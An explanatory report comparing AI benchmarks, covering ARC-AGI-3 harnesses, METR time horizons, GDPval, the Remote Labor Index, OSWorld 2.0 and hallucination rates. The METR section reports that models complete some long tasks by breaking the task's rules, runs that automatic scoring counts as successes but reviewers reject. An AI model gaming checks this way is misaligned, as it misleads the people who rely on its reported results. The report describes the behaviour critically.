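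OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports. In September GPT-6 Astra, which Microsoft was beginning to offer in Foundry, scored 62.7%. All these results come from the same basic harness.

The squared formula makes the rise look steeper than it was. A model that cuts its actions from five times the baseline to twice the baseline raises its score only from 4% to 25%, while cutting them further to the baseline adds another 75 points. Still, most of the improvement must have come from finishing levels that earlier models could not finish, since even the most wasteful completions would have earned those models higher scores than they got.

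*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that the model wrote itself short notes in a kind of algebra, recording where objects were, which control moved what, and the order of its planned moves. ARC Prize found that the best models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they have worked it out, to play about as efficiently as people. It had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even in games they could solve.

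### Why the same model also scored 99.9%

ARC Prize also tested Astra on the same private games with a different harness, and Astra scored 99.9%. The two harnesses keep different information between moves.

ARC Prize's Standard harness discards a model's hidden reasoning after each move, and the model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, as a result, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

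OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. One keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI then said that its model had beaten Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The comparison was unfair because the 38.3% came from the easier public games and Claude's official 30.2% from private ones. But OpenAI had a good point about the settings. Chollet replied that developers could not use harnesses that were built for the test or contained knowledge of its format, but could use general settings open to every customer if they reported those settings and the cost.

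ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. One from Duke University, tuned by its designers on a few public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score came from the designers. Keeping a model's own reasoning is different because it gives the model no information about the games.

ARC Prize therefore added a second harness for Astra. This harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own settings for keeping reasoning and summarising long records. The table shows the results at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks.

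| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. Memory mattered more than extra thinking, which may also explain why "none" beats "low" on the Standard harness. With hidden reasoning off, a model has to work through the problem in its visible reply, which that harness keeps.

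Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because all three models played under the same conditions. TNW admits that its early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those two scores came from different harnesses, so the comparison made Astra's lead look much bigger than it was.

The 99.9% figure is more informative for customers, who can use the same settings. It is also fairer for comparison with people, who can remember their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness too, but losing all earlier thoughts after every move seems too strict a condition for a test of human level, since the people in San Francisco didn't play under it.

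### Three descriptions of human performance

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, and ARC Prize reports that Astra beat the median human on 96% of levels. These figures can all be true because they measure different things.

The 100% means that at least two people out of ten finished each of the 135 games, which was ARC Prize's requirement for including a game. It doesn't mean that any one person could finish all of them, or that a typical person would finish most. ARC-AGI-1 had a similar gap between group and individual results. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of 1,729 online workers who averaged 64% on a public set of puzzles, although 99% of those puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to each.

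OpenAI's 48% is the average human score under the same formula that the models face. A score that low is unsurprising, because someone who finishes every level with 40% more actions than the baseline scores 51%, and someone who gives up after three of five levels can score at most 40%. OpenAI calculated the average from ARC Prize's game logs, and it has an interest in a low human average because it sells models. It reports the figure alongside results on the public games, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% was about ten points below an average tester. The 48% is only a rough guide for Astra, which played harder games on which people would probably average less.

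The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If four out of ten people did, the baseline is the third-lowest action count among those four, and the six who did not complete the level are left out. On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

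In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum post about the paper, momom2 complained that the rules guaranteed people a high score and punished machines for anything less. The criticism was fair when ARC Prize compared "100%" for people with "below 1%" for machines. But the same rules also mean that Astra has beaten a tougher standard than the performance of a typical person, who would not have finished some of these levels.

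A system that takes fewer actions can still cost more. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonus for solving it.

### Preparation for the test

The formula counts only the experience a model gains inside a game, but what the model learned before also matters a great deal under Chollet's definition. A model trained on thousands of similar games may need few moves in a new one because of that practice, as an experienced chess player does.

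Claude Opus 5 is the best-documented case of a model whose ARC-AGI-3 score may reflect training on similar games. Anthropic developed it after the test's format was public and has not explained the jump in its score. The Decoder reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less over Claude Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results came without such a check, so they are open to the same doubt.

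The very low scores in March should also be treated with some caution. *DiG-bench* (2026) includes versions of five public games that use short strings of text in place of coloured grids. People needed fewer steps than the models in the original games, but not in the text versions. The original games may therefore have tested both how fast models learn and how well they handle pictures and space. But five games are a small sample, and the text versions could not reproduce the spatial logic exactly.

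By November several models on general sale had perfect or almost perfect scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which Microsoft sells, 99.09% and 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores should be compared with Astra's 99.9% rather than its 62.7%, unless a Standard-harness result shows otherwise. Cheaper models score much lower on the ARC-AGI-3 games, even when they do well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gets 78.1% on the puzzles but only 5.81% on the games.

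In April Chollet had said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize had also presented its human results as proof that AGI did not yet exist, calling the data set "the receipt" for that claim in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The data set can no longer serve as proof of that after Astra.

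ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra an AGI, while AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that the head of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI were saying AGI had arrived. ARC Prize's decision was consistent with its statement at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its reasons are sound. The games are small and have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most problems outside a test, and a player does not have to remember anything once a game is over.

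Astra's result shows that a commercial model can work out the rules and goal of a small, unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people who finish it. In March no model could do this reliably. When ARC Prize published the result, it had not announced a successor to the test, but it was considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

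## How long a task a model can finish alone

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person a few minutes, but most paid work takes hours, days or weeks. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tries to measure how long a task a model can finish on its own, based on how long the task takes a person. It calls this length the model's time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. When a model does complete a task, it is typically several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

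### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, given only examples to infer the rules from, takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a trading simulator so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours.

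METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. This excludes failed attempts, which made up almost half of the attempts at the longer tasks. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves because they had no usable human times for them.

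Next, a model tries each task several times as an agent (eight times in the original study, six now). Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, the pass mark is a typical human result. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes people. Fitting the curve gives h, the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling the task length always changes that term by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two.

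In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the tasks but objected to measuring their difficulty by how long they take humans. Some work that is slow for people, such as long division, is trivial for a machine. On METR's tasks, though, human time is a good guide to difficulty. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explains about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates.

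### From 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours

The table gives METR's estimates, with 95% intervals for the recent models.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
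| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The GPT-4 value comes from METR (2026), which released an expanded set of tasks that January. The values for o1 and GPT-5 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The rest come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copied them from METR's data file in October 2026. The file then had no value for any OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.4 or any Google model newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both companies have since released newer models.

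METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March 2026 it found a mistake in a setting that limits how closely the curve follows the data, and the corrected estimate is 12.0 hours. The change is small compared with the uncertainty interval of 5 to 61 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

The trend is more certain than any single value, because if the tasks happen to be easy for models, all the horizons will be too long. But the published doubling times imply very different rates of growth.

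| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4 times |
| Since 2019, expanded tasks | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, expanded tasks, corrected | 129 days (104–158) | 7.1 times |
| Since 2024, expanded tasks, before the correction | 89 days | 17 times |

The 129-day figure is the best guide to recent progress because it includes the correction and covers more models than the 89-day figure, which is based on a short period. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January estimates, puts recent growth at about ten times a year. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and developers can no longer scale it up as quickly.

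Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, the difficulty for models hardly rises. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1 was almost entirely in the easy range between 2 and 30 minutes. The later improvement from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 is more impressive because it was not confined to that range.

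### Extending one model's curve to 99%

Marcus also objected to the 50% success rate, which few customers would accept from an accountant. Using the 80% horizon partly addresses this objection, and the two horizons together determine the whole curve of success rate against task length.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take 720 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks that take 70 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the part of the formula inside σ must equal ln 4, or 1.386. Since ln 720 − ln 70 = 2.331, β is 1.386/2.331, or about 0.595. A success rate of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, and ln 99 is 4.595. Dividing by 0.595 gives 7.72, so a task with a 99% success rate must be shorter than 720 minutes by a factor of e^7.72, roughly 2,260, which makes it 19 seconds long. The table applies the same calculation to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

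| Success rate | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 3 minutes |

Claude has the longer time horizon at a 50% success rate, and Gemini has the longer one at every higher rate shown, so the ranking depends on how much reliability a buyer needs. But the two models' intervals overlap, and Gemini's lead at 80% could easily be chance.

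The last row only shows what the formula implies. If Claude's 50% horizon were only 6 hours, which is inside its interval, and its 80% horizon stayed at 70 minutes, its 99% horizon would rise from 19 seconds to 95. A weaker result on long tasks would therefore make the model look five times better on very short ones. The formula also assumes one smooth curve for all task lengths, but Fithian found a flat stretch, and Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rates between tasks under and over a minute. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

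METR's main reply to the objection is that the 80% and 50% horizons grow at nearly the same rate. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If that continues, models will reach 80% success on tasks of a given length later than they reach 50%, but the delay won't grow. Claude Opus 4.6's two horizons differ by a factor of ten, so its delay would be about 14 months at the 129-day doubling rate.

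A 50% success rate can still be useful if failures are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes a person 12 hours, checking the model's result takes one, and the person does the whole task when the model fails. The person then spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 12 = 7 hours, five fewer than without the model. Repeated attempts help less than you might expect from a 50% success rate. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a second try would not have helped with many of the failed tasks.

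### Too few long tasks

METR can locate a model's 50% horizon only if it has enough tasks that the model usually fails. The January expansion raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) already said that the best models could do almost all of the expanded set. METR now warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable, so it reported "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview even though the fitted curve gives 17.4.

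Longer tasks are expensive to make. Timing three people on one 40-hour task takes 120 hours of expert work, and more if some of them fail.

Some models also complete tasks by breaking the rules, and this problem is worse on long tasks. Metavert reports METR's finding that, on tasks over eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes. The 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how such runs are counted. It is about 11.3 hours if they count as failures, about 71 hours if METR leaves them out, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest is the most relevant to customers, because they can't use a result that breaks the rules of the job, though the model might have been able to finish some of those tasks within the rules.

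### Contractors and people who know the code

The people METR timed were skilled but new to each project. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of problems from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain that software. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, which was less often than the maintainers' times predicted.

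A task that takes a newcomer 12 hours might therefore take an insider between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. METR accepts this and compares its tasks to work for a new employee or a freelancer. Reading "12 hours" as a day and a half of an experienced employee's work greatly overstates the amount of work involved.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also calls the sample of timed people biased and far too small. Omitting failed attempts is one possible source of error, because people who give up on a task might have needed longer than those who finish. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the models' horizons rose by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the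 analysis.

Missing context and a poor sample are therefore serious problems for estimating how long the horizons are, but much less serious for estimating the trend. Halving every horizon would delay each milestone by only one doubling time. But if METR gave its harder tasks to better people, that could distort the doubling time too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

### Tidy tasks and real work

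METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a definite way to check the answer. They involve no colleagues or other agents, and few have limited resources or heavy penalties for mistakes. Witkin argues that a benchmark like this provides almost no evidence about whether models could replace workers.

Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that tidiness does not create the trend, but the evidence is limited because software could score even the messiest of these tasks. METR has since found that models succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result than when the scoring is automatic.

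METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less robust data. Horizons also grew exponentially in those fields, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model's programming horizon is a poor guide to what it can do in a hospital office, for example.

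*Research acceleration*, an OpenAI update from November 2026, offers a more direct test by estimating how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rates put the 50% horizon for this work at two or three hours, well below METR's value for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the previous winter. Success also depended on the type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

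In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. He estimates that horizons on the benchmark are 33 times as long as in real work for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. But he extrapolated his benchmark figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The longest 80% horizon in the table of METR's estimates is 3.1 hours, which is about 12 times his real-work estimate for OpenAI and 21 times his estimate for Google.

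Those gaps are not much bigger than the one between contractors and maintainers. If the companies estimated task lengths for staff who already know the work, that familiarity could explain most of the discrepancy, and messiness would matter less than Naam suggests. Either way, a manager at one of these companies who wants a job done right four times out of five should expect to hand over only minutes of work at a time.

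On 20 November, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at programming. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No program can check the results of either task, so reinforcement learning is hard to apply to them.

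## Paid office work

Two well-known tests of paid work use human judges because no program can check the work, and their results seem to contradict each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat a professional in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval in April 2026, but it produced work that a client would accept for only 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### GDPval: a model's document beside a professional's

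*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and chose the occupations in each with the highest total earnings that involve mostly computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote as a spreadsheet. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm combines two field reports into one report on an insurance claim. The average task takes an experienced professional seven hours.

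The published results come from 220 of these tasks. An expert in the occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. One comparison takes over an hour. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so the rankings partly reflect taste. They could sometimes guess which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

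Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals. Because ties count in the model's favour, parity is somewhat above 50%. For example, if two equally good professionals competed and 14% of the comparisons were ties, each would win 43% and so win or tie 57%.

Models passed that point within months. In February 2026 the top score was 74%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). That score combined 60% wins and 14% ties, so experts preferred the model's work more than twice as often as the professional's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

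A newer model is not always better at office work. OpenAI did not include GDPval in its results for GPT-6 Astra, but Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Astra on its own adaptation of the test, GDPval-AA v2. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol, and may have stopped too early.

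The tasks are more clearly defined than most office work. The request and attached files contain everything the model needs to know, except what it can find on the web. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that requires talking to coworkers, using a company's own software or knowing things nobody has written down, and they found that models did worse when the request contained less background. Brand and Burnham point out that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

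### The Remote Labor Index: a whole freelance project

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected finished projects, most of which freelancers had already sold to clients. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects in 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Each consists of the client's brief, the files that came with it and the professional's finished work. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project (median 11.5). The average price was $633 (median $200).

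Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the majority decides. The agent succeeds if its work fulfils the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, far more often than the experts on GDPval. This is less impressive because almost everything the agents made was unacceptable, and it is easy to agree on obvious failures such as broken files.

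The best agent in October 2025, a commercial product called Manus, successfully completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. GPT-5 completed 1.7% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2%, so it mostly succeeded on cheap ones. Evaluators found that 46% of all the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files. Some videos ran for a few seconds when the client had asked for several minutes.

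The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much better results from 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, or about 38 projects, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The best Gemini model on the chart, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 1.25%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the update to July and puts Fable 5's score at 16.1%.

More time and better tools account for some of the rise. In the first round, agents had one hour per project and little useful software. The 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The model matters too, since Fable 5 scored nearly twice as much as Opus 4.8 in the same harness, although Fable 5 also had a larger budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8.

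At up to $150 per run and a success rate of 15.8%, AI may not be cheaper than a freelancer, who typically charged $200. A client who couldn't tell in advance which projects would succeed would pay up to about $950 ($150/0.158) for each acceptable result, plus the cost of checking the failures. The actual figure would be lower because many runs cost less than the limit.

Checking the work also takes people. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models were about the same as those from human evaluators. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times what human evaluators gave it. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D file.

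### Why one model can score 84.9% and 6.3%

Length doesn't seem to explain why the agents do worse on freelance projects, although these take people 29 hours on average, against seven for GDPval tasks, and Brand and Burnham mention this as one reason. The Center for AI Safety found that the agents' success rates did not fall as the human working time rose, so METR's time horizons don't carry over to this test. Scores were also low on APEX-Agents, whose tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law take people only about two hours. The top score in February 2026 was 30%, when the best on GDPval was already 74%. These short tasks may be difficult because the model is given folders full of irrelevant files, or because the developers deliberately made the tasks harder for models.

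The difference in grading is also unlikely to explain the full 79-point gap. Both tests compare the machine's work with a person's and count a tie as a success. The freelance test also requires that a client would accept the result, which is stricter than asking which of two documents is better and could lower a score by some points.

Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work. GDPval tasks mainly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index is weighted heavily towards images, animation, sound and 3D models, because its organisers chose projects that evaluators could view or hear in a web browser. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. To do that well, an agent has to operate design software and see what is wrong with what it has made. Mazeika and colleagues found the few early successes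 mainly in sound editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and code for interactive charts, most of which an agent can do without design software.

A law firm will therefore learn more from GDPval, and a design studio from the Remote Labor Index. Neither is a random sample of office work, and both leave out client conversations and teamwork, which take up a large part of many jobs. Even a perfect score on both would not show that a model could replace an employee. Brand and Burnham expect models with high scores to change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending less time producing work and more time assigning and checking it.

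Google prefers to cite the Vals Index, which combines tests in finance, law and programming, and reports a score of 68.9% for Gemini 4 Argon. The score has no human baseline, so it is useful only for choosing between models.

### Full completion and partial credit on a computer

Office workers also have to move information between programs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks of this kind, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow written instructions, pick the right amounts out of messy receipts, look for the orders in an email account and a bank account, and deal with a new email that changes the task halfway through. It also has to notice that some of the information is inconsistent and ask a simulated user about it.

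The scoring program checks the final result of each task on an average of 27 points. An agent's partial score is the average share of points it earns, and its completion rate is the share of tasks on which it earns every point. An agent that earns 100%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 40% of the points on five tasks has a partial score of 74% but a completion rate of 20%.

When the test came out in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. It must have averaged 43% on the tasks it did not complete, so it did not come close to finishing most of them. GPT-5.5 completed about 13% of the tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of the older OSWorld test, whose tasks take people about two minutes.

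The agents could click, type and write code well, but they failed because they lost track of conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. An employee who worked this way would need constant supervision.

In September OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, with Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 65.7%. The 72.6% is a partial score, so it should be compared with 54.8%, not 20.6%. Even that comparison is rough, because OpenAI used a revised version of the test and only the tasks that work without internet access, of which there are 82 according to *RSIAgent* (2026). From the partial score alone, the share of tasks Astra fully completed could be anywhere from zero to 72.6%. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, less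 than half the median time of a skilled person on the full set, but this speed has little value if the work is sent back.

Another test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, gives an idea of the likely gap. It has 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry and lists both a pass rate and a more lenient score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is in first place, passing 45.9% of the tasks with a score of 77.4%. Astra, also a commercial model, passes 42.6%, or four fewer tasks, with a score of 73.1%. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, Artificial Analysis reports that Astra met every requirement in 31% of its attempts.

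### What a hallucination rate counts

A wrong answer that sounds right can do more damage in an office than no answer. Artificial Analysis uses a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience to measure how often models give such answers. It found a hallucination rate of 15% for Gemini 4 Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

This does not mean that half of Astra's answers are wrong. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which includes the ones it declined to answer:

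hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

It measures what a model does when it doesn't know something. The table works out what the published rates mean for 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No correct answer given, but no wrong one either | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% |
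| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 38 | 3 | 92% |

Astra was wrong on about 23% of the questions it attempted, compared with 13% for Argon. Astra answered more questions correctly, but Argon was better at declining questions it couldn't answer. The test's overall score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, and the results are almost equal, at 43 for Astra and 42 for Argon.

Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, Astra is slightly ahead. Argon is ahead once the harm is more than about 1.14 times the good. In a tax office or a hospital, a wrong answer usually does much more harm than that, so Argon would be the safer choice for questions like these. But this test has no human baseline either. A person asked about an unfamiliar subject would get far fewer than 63 out of 100 right, and might well say "I don't know"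 more often.

The improvement from Sol to Astra is large. Sol almost never declined to answer a question, while Astra declined about half of those it couldn't answer correctly. Astra also got four more questions right, so the improvement didn't come only from answering less often.

### Larger jobs for Claude Fable 5.2

Benchmarks need tasks that many systems can repeat, which excludes requests such as "start a business". Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave requests like this to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, shortly before customers could use it. He described both what worked and what went wrong in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. However, he is one experienced user who chose his own tasks, and nobody gave the same tasks to people.

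In the cleanest success, Mollick asked Fable to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this, and Fable read the code of two apps to find out how to control the lights, knob and joystick. It then wrote six games that suited the device, and everything worked the first time without any corrections from Mollick.

Mollick also asked Fable for a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable evaluated 22 ideas and selected a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It processed the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and estimated the newsletter's chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick thought the plan was as good as one from a team of his business students.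 He stopped before the launch because he feared that customers would get little for their money. Much of what the business needed to run did not exist yet, and he guessed that a person would have to work on it for a few hours a week.

Mollick also asked Fable to recreate a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. Fable built a website that covers 35 major works, with notes drawn from Auden's own criticism. Mollick found no major errors in it, nor did several other AI systems, and he estimated that people would have needed months to make it. However, the first version was accurate but very dull, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable also explained the rhythm and wording of poems with great confidence, without looking up what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed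 it out, but none of the agents it had used as critics and fact-checkers had raised these problems.

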